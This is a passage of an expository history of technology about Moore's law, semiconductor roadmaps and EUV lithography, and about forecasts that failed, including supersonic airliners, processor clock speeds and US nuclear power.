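Despite his title, Kelly also concedes that people can change the speed of Moore's law, writing that they have little sway over it "other than its doubling period". For more than three decades, he reports, IBM set the pace in hard disks and increased their density by about 25 per cent a year, which kept its profits comfortable. When smaller competitors began to improve faster, IBM ordered an increase of 60 per cent a year, and by the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100 per cent. The doubling time fell from three years to less than one.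 Kelly guesses that the doubling period for chips might have been five years if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

A time trend is defined almost entirely by its doubling period. Between 1965 and 1991, doubling every five years would have multiplied the number of components by 37, and doubling every two years by more than 8,000. Kelly has a good argument that chip makers anywhere would have moved towards smaller components, but almost no argument that they would have had the personal computer by the 1980s.

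Wally Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, offers a more exact version of the case for inevitability. In most manufacturing, firms become more efficient as they gain experience. If $V$ is the total number of switches that the industry has ever made, from vacuum tubes to transistors on chips, then the cost of each new one follows

$$c = aV^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Every doubling of $V$ cuts the cost by the same percentage. Rhines concludes that costs will inevitably keep falling, whatever happens to Moore's law.

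This regularity is also conditional, since it relates cost to output, and output grew extremely fast. Moore notes that each year for a period in the 1970s, the industry more than doubled the total number of transistors ever made. Customers bought them because they were getting cheaper, so causation runs in both directions, and the straight line on Rhines's graph cannot show how much of the fall in cost came from experience. The line also cannot explain why firms built factories for customers who had not yet appeared, but Noyce's pricing can, because he based it on the expected cost.

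### Whether the law ever held

Tuomi, by contrast, argues that Moore's law "never was valid" and did not drive the industry. Part of his evidence is the chip that appeared to confirm the first forecast, a CCD memory with 16,384 bits. Moore's 1975 calculation treated it as having about 64,000 components, but Moore himself later gave the number as 32,000. Intel stopped making the chip after a few months, so it was probably not the cheapest per component. The 8080 microprocessor, which Intel was also selling by then, had 4,500 transistors.

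Tuomi is right that the forecast failed in its original terms. But as a forecast of the most complex chip, it was very good for an extrapolation from a handful of points. After a thousandfold increase, it was off by a factor of two, which amounts to one year's error in ten.

His case against the eighteen-month version is stronger. Moore said that he never gave that figure, and that a colleague at Intel got it by combining the two-year doubling with faster clock speeds. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every eighteen months would have given the Pentium 4 of 2000 about 1.5 billion, but it had 42 million. Claims about the price of computing were no more accurate. Studies up to about 1990 found that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year, which means halving every 23 to 37 months.

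The same microprocessors fit the two-year version well over the whole period, going from 2,250 transistors to 42 million in 29 years, which is a doubling about every 25 months. But the pace was uneven. Tuomi calculates doubling times of roughly 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor and 54 months for the early Pentium families. The count then rose sharply when Intel began putting large amounts of memory on the same chip. A plan for a particular product based on the two-year rule could therefore have been badly wrong.

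Tuomi's second claim, that the law was not a driver, is hard to reconcile with his own history. He describes an industry "continuously falling forward", in which firms sold chips below cost and hoped that Moore's law would hold and rescue them, so they were acting on an expectation. His argument about demand is stronger. Calculators, then personal computers, then the internet created buyers for chips that the industry could already make or soon would, and no forecast of component counts could have guaranteed those buyers.

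### What fulfilled itself

These revisions make it harder to call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore changed both the rate and the kind of chip he was counting, and others measured processing power or price instead of the number of components. Noyce helped to hide the changes in 1977, when he reprinted Moore's graph in a popular article as a picture of circuits in general. If people attach the name to whichever curve is rising at the expected rate, the law will always look accurate, even if belief in it has no effect. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* acknowledges that the meaning kept changing but still calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it is unclear which version came true.

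The width of the lines on a chip is a better candidate for a self-fulfilling prophecy than any version of Moore's law, because its definition stayed fixed. Moore's figures for 1959 to 1975 imply that finer lines doubled the density of components about every three years. When he checked again in 1995, line width had stayed almost exactly on the same course, even though the gains from what he called "cleverness" had disappeared and charge-coupled devices had failed. He also described new manufacturing processes as arriving about every three years, each doubling the density. Firms came to recognize this schedule and deliberately continue it, and an industry roadmap made it official in the 1990s.

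Belief in the forecast cannot explain how the three-year rhythm began, because the rhythm existed before anyone planned by it. It presumably came from the time engineers needed to develop a process and the money each generation earned. From the late 1970s, the expectation of a next generation helped keep the rhythm steady, because firms that shared it were working towards the same date. Moore and Mead both say that belief drove the industry. They saw the industry develop first-hand, but they also spent years promoting the forecast and may overrate its influence.

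A firm could believe in Moore's law and still decline to pay for the next step. In the slump of 1984 and 1985, Intel had a leading design for a one-megabit memory chip but would have had to spend \$400 million on new factories to sell it in quantity. Nobody was making money on memory, and Moore recalled that the decision not to build the factories was very easy. Intel left the memory business. Ten years later, other firms were about to sell memory chips with 64 times the capacity.

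## Semiconductor roadmaps: Moore's law as a shared plan

Even a chip maker willing to pay for the next generation of chips could not build it alone. Factories print circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive film. Finer lines often require light of a shorter wavelength, and a new wavelength requires new light sources, lenses, masks, films and inspection tools, most of them from different companies. *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie* (Schubert 2007), a German study based on interviews with chip makers and their suppliers, puts the time from laboratory to mass production at 15 to 20 years.

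A supplier therefore has to start long before anyone places an order, and its work is worth little if another part of the system is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier must spend $c$ and will earn $R$ only if ten other suppliers are also ready. If it gives each of them an independent chance $p$ of being ready, the investment pays on average only when

$$p^{10}R > c$$

With $R = 2c$, the supplier must be at least 93 per cent sure of each of the others. If it is only 90 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten will be ready is 35 per cent, and it does better to keep its money. The others reason in the same way, so doubt can prevent a generation of chips that is physically possible. A timetable that everyone trusts reduces this risk by raising $p$.

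The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* why this problem grew worse. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left basic research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Other chip makers copied them, and long-range research moved to equipment makers, universities and government laboratories. These organizations depended on one another but could see little of each other's work.

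### From Sematech to the international roadmap

American chip makers started to organize because they were losing to Japan. In 1982 their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, set up a corporation to fund university research. In 1987 fourteen companies founded Sematech, a manufacturing consortium in Texas, and Robert Noyce of Intel became its first chief executive. The Defense Department paid about half of Sematech's budget. Sematech soon concentrated on helping American equipment makers, because chip makers with worse machines could not keep up with Japan.

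In November 1992 Sematech organized and paid for a workshop on what the industry would need over the next fifteen years. The results grew into the 1994 National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), hundreds of scientists and engineers from universities, industry and government worked on the American roadmap. Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions, cites the 1994 edition's reason for a roadmap, which was that technology was becoming so complex that the industry might not keep up its historical rate of progress without "a common vision".

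In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). A chip company manager gave Schubert a practical reason for the invitation. On visits to Japan he had sat through presentations showing that the American roadmap was wrong, and he concluded that the best way to be right was to include the critics.

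The ITRS had a steering committee and working groups for lithography, wiring, testing, packaging and a dozen other subjects. The groups met in private, presented their results at three public conferences a year and published a full edition every other year. The members were recognized experts, most of them from companies, who volunteered and were not elected or formally appointed.

The groups also found work that nobody was doing. In 1992 they noticed that measurement, contamination control and several other fields mattered to every stage of manufacturing, yet companies had no department in charge of them and often no budget for them. The organizers later gave such fields their own working groups.

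### Targets by year

Each edition of the roadmap consisted largely of tables, with years across the top and technical requirements down the side. The 1994 edition scheduled a minimum line width of 0.35 micrometres for 1995, 0.25 for 1998, 0.18 for 2001 and so on down to 0.07 for 2010. Each width is about 0.7 times the one before, which doubles the number of components per unit area, since $1/0.7^2 \approx 2$. Once the working groups had fixed the line width for a year, they could calculate most of what the rest of the process would have to achieve. They also expected memory chips to hold four times as many bits every three years, or twice as many every eighteen months.

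The working groups coloured each target by how close engineers were to meeting it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of one. Engineers called the point where the red boxes began the "red brick wall".

The colours roughly matched how the work was divided. Companies themselves paid for the next two generations. The whole research community shared the cost of testing ideas for the two after that. For the fifth generation, about fifteen years away, the organizers looked mainly to universities, government laboratories and consortia. The roadmap named no preferred solution and allocated no money, so a red box amounted to a public request for ideas.

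### How well the targets held

Chip makers beat the 1994 schedule for line width. By Irei's dates, microprocessor makers reached 0.18 micrometres in October 1999 and 0.13 in July 2001, about two and three years early, respectively. An executive at a supplier told Schubert that the official timing was "fake". The executive said that every company had its own real roadmap and wanted to beat the public one, so the experts made the public one a little slow. Chip makers treated their shared estimate as a minimum, unlike supercomputer designers, who may have treated theirs as a ceiling.

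Memory capacity fell far behind schedule. The 1994 edition expected a 64-gigabit memory chip in 2010, but the largest in mass production that year held about 4 gigabits. Quadrupling capacity every three years required larger chips or cleverer layouts as well as finer lines, and the gains from chip size and layout fell short, as Moore had predicted in 1975.

Irei's comparison of successive roadmap editions shows how the working groups adjusted their targets for the area of a memory cell, which stores one bit.

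| Edition | Target for 2013 (square micrometres) | Target for 2016 (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 | 0.0019 |
| 2005 | 0.0061 | 0.0030 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 | 0.0018 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 | 0.0016 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 | 0.0019 |

In 2001 a cell took up 0.135 square micrometres, and nobody knew how to make the cell planned for 2013. Yet the size that the roadmap's 2013 edition gave for that year was only 15 per cent above the target set in 2001. The 2011 edition's figure for 2013 was off by half, though it was set only two years ahead. Some of the 2001 target's accuracy must be luck, since the groups loosened, tightened and loosened it again in the meantime. In making these changes, they were correcting a forecast at least as much as they were holding anyone to a commitment.

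Irei credits the roadmap with getting research on the memory cell started in time. The 2001 edition warned that shrinking the existing design would not be enough twelve years later. Researchers had found a solution by 2007, a radically different transistor structure, and manufacturers were using it by 2013. Irei's claim is plausible, but researchers at the memory companies could also have seen the problem in their own data, and there is no comparable industry without a roadmap to compare them with.

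### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip (1998) used Moore's law to explain how an expectation acquires this kind of force. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) was that people convert promises into requirements. For example, an engineer says that a chip with four times the capacity will be possible in three years. If colleagues and competitors take this seriously, they put it on their research agendas and break it down into tasks with specifications and deadlines. A laboratory that then misses the specification has failed to meet a requirement, even though three years earlier the chip was only a possibility and no customer had asked for it.

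Disco and van der Meulen (2009), who edited the book containing van Lente and Rip's essay, describe the effects in the chip industry. Laboratories work harder when they risk falling short of the predicted value. Electronics firms decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that need chips nobody can make yet. Governments subsidize their own firms to keep them from falling behind, as the Dutch and West German governments did with Philips and Siemens in the 1980s.

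Attention from outsiders can also make a technology's promise more credible. When van Lente and Rip studied membrane technology, which is used to filter liquids and gases, one interviewee told them that the field must be worth taking into account now that someone from a university was writing its history.

In *Mediating Instruments and Making Markets* (2007), the accounting scholars Peter Miller and Ted O'Leary studied this process in company budgeting. In the textbook method, a firm builds a new factory if the expected income is worth more than the cost. A chip maker can't estimate that income in isolation, because it depends on whether other firms will have the right machines and materials ready. Miller and O'Leary call Moore's law and the roadmaps "mediating instruments", which managers used to connect what scientists thought possible with what a finance department would approve, and to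 coordinate their investments with those of other firms.

The people Schubert interviewed used the roadmap in much this way, though few trusted its dates. A manager at a research consortium called it a successful process, "apart from the fact that it's completely unable to predict anything". He thought it mainly helped engineers who believed in a technology win support from management. He added that purchase orders and signed contracts decided the matter in the end.

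Suppliers had good reason to be cautious about the roadmap's dates. The American firm Silicon Valley Group tried to have lithography machines using 193-nanometre light ready by the date in the roadmap. In June 1999 five customers pulled out of the programme, partly because the company had fallen behind schedule and partly because chip makers had found that they could keep using improved versions of the previous machines. Its Dutch competitor ASML bought the company in 2001. Schubert applies to the roadmap Thomas's sentence that situations people define as real are real in their consequences, and adds that a company that believed the roadmap's dates would very probably go bankrupt.

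### Extreme ultraviolet lithography, from table to factory

The longest test of a roadmap target was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a regular pattern with a single exposure is about

$$w = k\,\frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k$ cannot fall below 0.25. The best machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres have an aperture of 1.35, which limits them to about 36 nanometres. EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres even with an aperture of 0.33.

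Such light is very hard to use because air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light. After eleven reflections only 2 per cent is left, so the source must be extremely bright. In the design that eventually worked, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second and turns them into glowing plasma.

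Researchers in Japan projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel and other chip makers formed a company that paid American national laboratories to develop the technology. Paolo Gargini, the Intel executive who chaired the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), estimated in 2002 that the whole infrastructure would cost about \$1 billion. He wrote that no single company or consortium could afford the new wavelengths the industry then planned. ASML later put its own spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion.

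The working group on lithography at first preferred a less radical step. In the 2001 edition it favoured 157-nanometre light for chips with 65-nanometre lines, and in the 2003 edition it still listed this light among the preferred solutions for 45 nanometres. In May 2003 Intel announced that it would not use 157-nanometre light. The other chip makers and suppliers then gave up too, after the industry had spent several hundred million dollars. Their withdrawal resembled Merton's bank run, because a technology that only Intel's competitors would buy was no longer worth finishing. The loss mattered little because chip makers found that they could put water between the lens and the silicon, which shortens 193-nanometre light to an effective 134 nanometres.

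EUV moved up as a result. The 2005 edition listed it as one of three options for 45-nanometre lines in 2010, and the industry was to choose among them in 2007 and 2008. All the chip makers in Schubert's interviews treated EUV as certain, but their suppliers did not. One maker of specialized components said he would believe in it when he had the orders. In early 2006 Intel postponed its introduction of EUV, and suppliers now thought the technology needed another big customer to champion it.

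ASML delivered two trial machines to research centres in 2006. It shipped its first pre-production machines in 2010, the year the roadmap had tentatively scheduled for mass production. Their light sources delivered around 10 watts, but a factory needed about 250 to process wafers fast enough to pay for the machine. Chip makers kept using 193-nanometre light and printed the finest layers in several passes, each adding lines between those already there. This was slow and expensive, but it let them keep making circuits denser for years without the machines intended for that purpose.

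In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 per cent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and to contribute another €1.4 billion to its research. ASML then bought Cymer, the American company that was developing the light source. The source reached 250 watts in 2017. Samsung announced production with EUV in October 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019, eight or nine years after the date in the 2005 edition. Intel, which had led the American programme in 1997, did not sell chips made with EUV until 2023.

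For a decade, nearly everyone influential in the industry expected EUV lithography to be ready within a few years. That expectation sustained funding, though it did nothing to make the light from the tin droplets brighter. An investor who judged the machine on its own results would have had many chances to quit, and ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, did quit. ASML's customers had a practical reason to persist, since they had no other affordable way to print much finer lines. But finer lines were worth the investment only because these customers expected to keep making denser chips.

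The delay also shows that the industry was committed to making finer lines, but not to a particular way of making them. Chip makers dropped one wavelength, waited for another and extended the use of a third. Yan Borodovsky, who ran advanced lithography at Intel, told a 2006 conference that Moore's law set the common goals, while the roadmap was there "to debate the Path". Schubert accordingly calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy but denies that the ITRS was one.

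### Moore's law as legislation

The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to a law passed by Congress. As Mody reports in IEEE Spectrum, Brock argues that the industry's leading institutions agreed, or "legislated", to maintain the trend because it helped them coordinate. Changing one manufacturing step affects the firms responsible for the steps before and after it, so firms need a shared target even when they don't know exactly what the others are doing. Mody contrasts this with Kevin Kelly's view that the trend comes from the materials. Mody still gives the materials a role, and compares Moore's law to economic laws such as supply and demand, which also combine physical facts with human behaviour.

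Like legislation, the roadmap was the deliberate product of committees, which met, argued and published numbers that they expected others to work towards. But Congress can punish people who break its laws, while the ITRS could not make Intel buy a machine. Its targets became binding only when a customer signed a contract. The working groups were also open to lobbying. Experts told Schubert that getting a technology onto the roadmap was not hard, and that one electron-beam method stayed there mainly because a Japanese government programme was paying for it. The working group removed it in 2005, after the programme had ended.

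Large customers had much more power than the roadmap committee. When Intel changed its mind about 157-nanometre light, the industry changed course within months, regardless of the recommendations in the current edition of the roadmap. The roadmap may be more like an industry standard than a statute, since firms follow a standard as long as they expect the biggest buyers to follow it.

### The end of the ITRS

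A public roadmap is most useful when many firms need to coordinate, but the number of firms making leading-edge chips kept shrinking. Irei reports that the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached \$14 billion in 2015. In 2001, around twenty companies made the most advanced logic chips, the kind used in processors. By 2016, only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were left.

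Many of the firms that dropped out kept designing chips and paid other companies to make them. TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, manufactures only for other companies. It started two generations behind the leaders and caught up in about ten years. Because it serves many customers, it can keep its factories busy when some customers' products sell badly, whereas a firm that makes only its own chips bears that risk alone.

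Four chip makers can settle their dates privately with the single supplier of EUV machines, and they have good reason to hide those dates from one another. Intel and Samsung left Sematech, and in 2015 a college of the State University of New York absorbed what remained of it. The Semiconductor Industry Association stopped sponsoring the ITRS. Its last edition, dated 2015, came out in July 2016 and predicted that after 2021 makers would stack transistors in layers instead of shrinking them, because further shrinking would no longer be economical.

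The engineers' association IEEE took over the work and continued it as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, with Gargini still in charge. It published the first full report in 2017. The new roadmap has a wider scope and focuses more on what computers, phones and networks will need. This shift began in 2005, when the ITRS added a direction called "More than Moore" for functions such as radio and sensing that do not improve just because their components get smaller.

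The trend had begun to slow before the ITRS ended. Intel said in July 2015 that its last two generations had each taken about two and a half years instead of two. The red brick wall for memory cells was twelve years away in 2001 and, on Irei's reading, four years away by 2017. This order suggests that rising costs and harder physics broke up the group of firms that needed a roadmap. The loss of the roadmap is unlikely to have caused the slowdown.

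### Moore's law in 2025 and 2026

Chip makers have kept releasing new generations without the ITRS. TSMC started volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips at the end of 2025, and Intel launched laptop processors made with its competing 18A process in January 2026. Such names no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.

The gains in density have become smaller. By TSMC's figures, its 5-nanometre process of 2020 fitted about 1.8 times as many logic transistors into the same area as its 7-nanometre process of 2018. Its 2-nanometre process fits at least 15 per cent more transistors of all kinds than a version of its 3-nanometre process that entered volume production two years earlier. At 15 per cent every two years, density takes about ten years to double. TSMC's two figures are not strictly comparable, because only the second includes the memory circuits on processors, which now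 shrink much less than logic does. The second figure matters more to customers because they buy whole chips.

The number of transistors in a finished product has stayed closer to Moore's law. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, has 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion on two. The count per product therefore doubled every 27 months, close to Moore's 1975 forecast, while the count per piece of silicon doubled every 44 months. As in earlier decades, progress appears closer to the law when people change what they count.

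Cost per transistor, the measure Moore began with, has fared worst. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, showed at a 2023 conference that the cost of 100 million logic gates had stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, around 2012. TSMC does not publish its prices, but trade-press estimates suggest that a 2-nanometre wafer costs about 10 to 50 per cent more than a 3-nanometre one. With 15 per cent more transistors on the wafer, each transistor would cost anywhere from 4 per cent less to 30 per cent more. Customers still pay because the new transistors use less power, which matters a great deal in phones and data centres.

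Schedules have stretched as well. TSMC's major generations entered production in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025, and it plans the next for 2028. ASML has built an EUV machine with a larger numerical aperture (0.55) that costs more than €300 million. Intel bought the first one, but TSMC said in 2025 that it did not need the machine for its 2028 generation. ASML faces the same problem that Silicon Valley Group had in 1999, though ASML's existing machines sell well enough that it can wait.

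The trend has therefore outlived the ITRS, at a slower pace and without the falling costs that once drove it. A few companies now sustain it through direct contracts, and they can say openly what would make them stop. In July 2025 Intel told investors that it might pause or abandon its next process, 14A, if it could not win a major outside customer. Japan's government, by contrast, has committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, which was founded in 2022, had never sold a chip, and aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

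## Trends that stopped: airliner speed, processor clock speed and nuclear power

Supercomputers, missiles and microchips all kept improving for decades while people expected them to. Anyone who studies only trends that lasted will always find belief and progress together, and may give belief too much credit. MacKenzie himself notes in the introduction to *Knowing Machines* that many people in the 1960s expected airliners to keep getting faster, but they didn't. The clock speed of processors and the growth of American nuclear power also fell short of confident forecasts. In all three cases, powerful organizations believed the forecast and spent heavily to meet it, though three well-known failures can't show how often such forecasts fail.

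### Airliner speed

The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600. If speed had tripled again over the next 22 years, airliners would have reached about 1,800 miles an hour in 1980. American officials chose that same speed for their planned supersonic transport (SST).

Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, traces how the US government came to pay for a supersonic transport (SST). A House committee recommended an SST in 1960, to protect American prestige and keep aircraft factories busy. The airlines had just spent several billion dollars on their first jets, and Bugos thinks that on their own they would have waited another 10 to 15 years. But Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and on 4 June 1963 Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on six. President Kennedy announced the American programme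 the next day.

Concorde's designers aimed for about 1,400 miles an hour, because at higher speeds the air heats an aircraft too much for aluminium. The Americans chose titanium so that their aircraft could fly faster. Kennedy offered up to \$750 million, or 75 per cent of the expected cost, and asked industry for the rest. Within two weeks four manufacturers said they probably could not take part on those terms, and the government later raised its share to 90 per cent. Even so, 26 airlines reserved 122 places on the delivery list, according to AirlineRatings' *The supersonic airliner that turned into a white elephant*.

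This is very close to what MacKenzie described in supercomputers. Designers set their target by a rival's machine that did not exist yet, and officials adjusted their pace to the rival's progress. The officials felt able to slow down when Britain cancelled, in 1965, a supersonic fighter that was to have supported Concorde's development.

Boeing won the contract with a design whose wing could swing back in flight, but abandoned that wing in October 1968 after nearly two years of development. The fixed-wing design that replaced it would probably have made the sonic boom 40 per cent more intense, and Bugos holds this change largely responsible for the growth of public opposition. President Nixon decided to continue anyway, but Congress ended the programme in March 1971.

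Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, so supersonic travel was physically possible. But its makers built only 20, and only British Airways and Air France flew them regularly. The Office of Technology Assessment (1980), in *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a study for Congress, explained why nobody was building a successor. Even an improved supersonic airliner would burn 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat as an ordinary one. It would cost about 1.2 times as much to operate with fuel at 50 cents a gallon, and about 1.5 times as much at \$2. Federal rules also banned sonic booms over land, which confined supersonic flight to the oceans. The office still estimated that manufacturers could sell about 400 aircraft between 1990 and 2010, but they sold none.

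Cost and noise ended this trend, and the airlines' preferences kept it from restarting. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown up to 15 per cent faster than existing jets. The airlines wanted lower fuel bills instead, and the next year Boeing dropped it for the design that became the 787. Engineers kept improving fuel efficiency, but passengers still travel at about the speed of the 707. Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Even if Boom's planned airliner succeeds, the trend will have paused for half a century, and the forecasters of the 1960s will still have been wrong.

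### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's 486 ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and its Pentium III reached 1 gigahertz (GHz) in 2000, a doubling about every two years.

The physical basis for this was a scaling rule that Robert Dennard and five co-authors published in 1974. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints their paper. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor $k$ and lower its voltage by the same factor. It can then switch $k$ times as fast. The power it uses in switching is roughly

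$$P = CV^2f$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $f$ is the clock speed and $C$ is the capacitance, which measures how much charge each switch has to move. Capacitance also falls by a factor of $k$, so the new power is

$$\frac{C}{k}\cdot\frac{V^2}{k^2}\cdot kf = \frac{CV^2f}{k^2}$$

The transistor also takes up $1/k^2$ of its former area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square centimetre than before. With $k = 1.4$, a typical value for one generation, designers got twice as many transistors in the same space, each 40 per cent faster, without extra cooling.

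The rule depends on lowering the voltage, which became impossible. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should be off, but the chip's heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get through. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase this leakage up to tenfold. Shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce the electrons' thermal energy. The insulating layers had also become thin enough to leak.

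Leakage was negligible for decades, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* reports that it came to approach the power used for switching. Manufacturers had to stop lowering the threshold voltage, and with it the operating voltage. *Looking Beyond Dennard Scaling*, a blog post by the chip company Rambus, says the breakdown is usually dated to 2005 to 2007. If $V$ stays fixed while everything else follows the rule, each transistor uses as much power as before. Each generation puts twice as many transistors in the same area, so the heat from that area doubles, and after three generations it is eight times as high.

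Intel designed the Pentium 4, launched in 2000, to do less work in each clock cycle so that the clock could run faster, and expected the design to reach 10 GHz. In June 2001 the company announced that its latest experimental transistors would allow processors to run at nearly 20 GHz in about 2007. The 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap projected slower increases, to 4.0 GHz in 2004, 6.7 GHz in 2007 and almost 29 GHz in 2016.

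The Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, so the roadmap was nearly right for that year and the curve alone gave no reason to worry. But Intel cancelled the Pentium 4's successor that May and a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that October. Its new desktop processors ran at about 3 GHz in 2007 and about 4 GHz in 2016. The fastest now reach 6 GHz for short periods.

Intel and its competitor AMD turned to putting several processors, or cores, on one chip, and both sold dual-core desktop chips from the spring of 2005. A slower clock needs a slightly lower voltage, and if the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed. Two cores at 80 per cent speed then use $2 \times 0.8^3 \approx 1.02$ times the power of one core at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work. By Amdahl's law, however, a program runs faster on them than on the single full-speed core only if they can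 share more than 40 per cent of its work. Programs had once sped up with every new chip, but programmers now had to rewrite many of them to benefit from the extra cores.

Physics was the main reason clock speeds stopped rising, though the price of cooling contributed. Enthusiasts have pushed Intel processors past 9 GHz with liquid helium, much as the designers of the ETA 10 used liquid nitrogen, but few customers want a computer that needs such cooling. Meanwhile the same firms, working from the same roadmap, kept increasing the number of transistors on a chip. This comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as the history of technology offers, because the firms' belief and spending were roughly equal for both trends, and the one that stopped had run into a limit set by the thermal energy of electrons.

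### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it kept raising its forecasts through the 1960s. Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants* observed that the top of one forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency collected successive forecasts of US nuclear capacity for 1980. The 1962 forecast was 40 gigawatts, followed by 95 in 1966, 151 in 1971 and 102 in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, closest to the 1962 forecast.

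Forecasts for 2000 were much further off. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994). Actual capacity was 98 gigawatts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

The forecasters had extrapolated demand for electricity, which had risen by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973. At that rate, demand grows almost ninefold in 27 years. This growth made the 1972 forecast look reasonable when it would otherwise have seemed absurd. Even the low end of its range was far above the 480 gigawatts of total generating capacity that the country had in 1975, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*.

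Government, manufacturers and utilities organized around the expected growth of nuclear power. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but their offers started a market. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973. Robert Noyce had similarly priced chips below cost at Fairchild, expecting higher volume to bring the cost down. The cost of chips fell as he expected, but the cost of reactors rose.

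Gielecki and Hewlett give average figures for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and without interest.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 |

Utilities learned to raise their cost estimates, but the estimates remained too low. Even when a plant was 90 per cent complete, they noticeably underestimated its final cost. Manufacturers had moved to very large reactors before anyone had much experience with smaller ones, and they built most to individual designs, so engineers had little chance to learn by repetition. Safety regulators also demanded changes during construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

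Growth in electricity demand slowed at about the same time, averaging 2.9 per cent a year from 1974 to 1993. At that rate, demand doubles in 24 years instead of nine. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978.

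Lost demand and rising costs probably stopped reactor orders, rather than public opposition, which is the popular explanation. The wave of deferrals came five years before Three Mile Island, and the last order came a year before it. Opposition still mattered, because it contributed to stricter and more expensive regulation, blocked sites and made a recovery harder. In 1989 Californian voters closed a working plant, Rancho Seco.

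France's state-owned utility kept building reactors even though electricity demand there also fell short of forecasts. In 1973, French planners expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used 303. These figures come from Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, which says the result was lasting overcapacity. Reactors came to supply most of France's electricity. Fission works the same way in France and the United States, so the different outcomes depended on who could decide to stop building. American utilities had to justify each plant to investors and state regulators, and most gave up.

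### What happens to a skill when the work stops

When a trend stops, the ability to build the technology can decline. Gielecki and Hewlett noted in 1994 that the lack of orders had weakened American reactor manufacturing and engineering. A Georgia utility completed two new reactors in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment had feared a similar decline in supersonic aircraft, and recommended research partly to preserve the necessary skills.

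MacKenzie and the sociologist Graham Spinardi took this idea much further in a chapter of *Knowing Machines*. They argued that much of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons is tacit, meaning that it consists of skills people have not written down and perhaps cannot, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. People acquire these skills by working alongside others or by long trial and error, so the skills can disappear if a whole generation stops practising them. MacKenzie and Spinardi were responding to the common claim that nobody can "uninvent" nuclear weapons because the knowledge of how to make them is permanent.

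Their evidence begins with Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers thought the physics was nearly complete. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of the growth came from practical problems such as casting explosives without bubbles.

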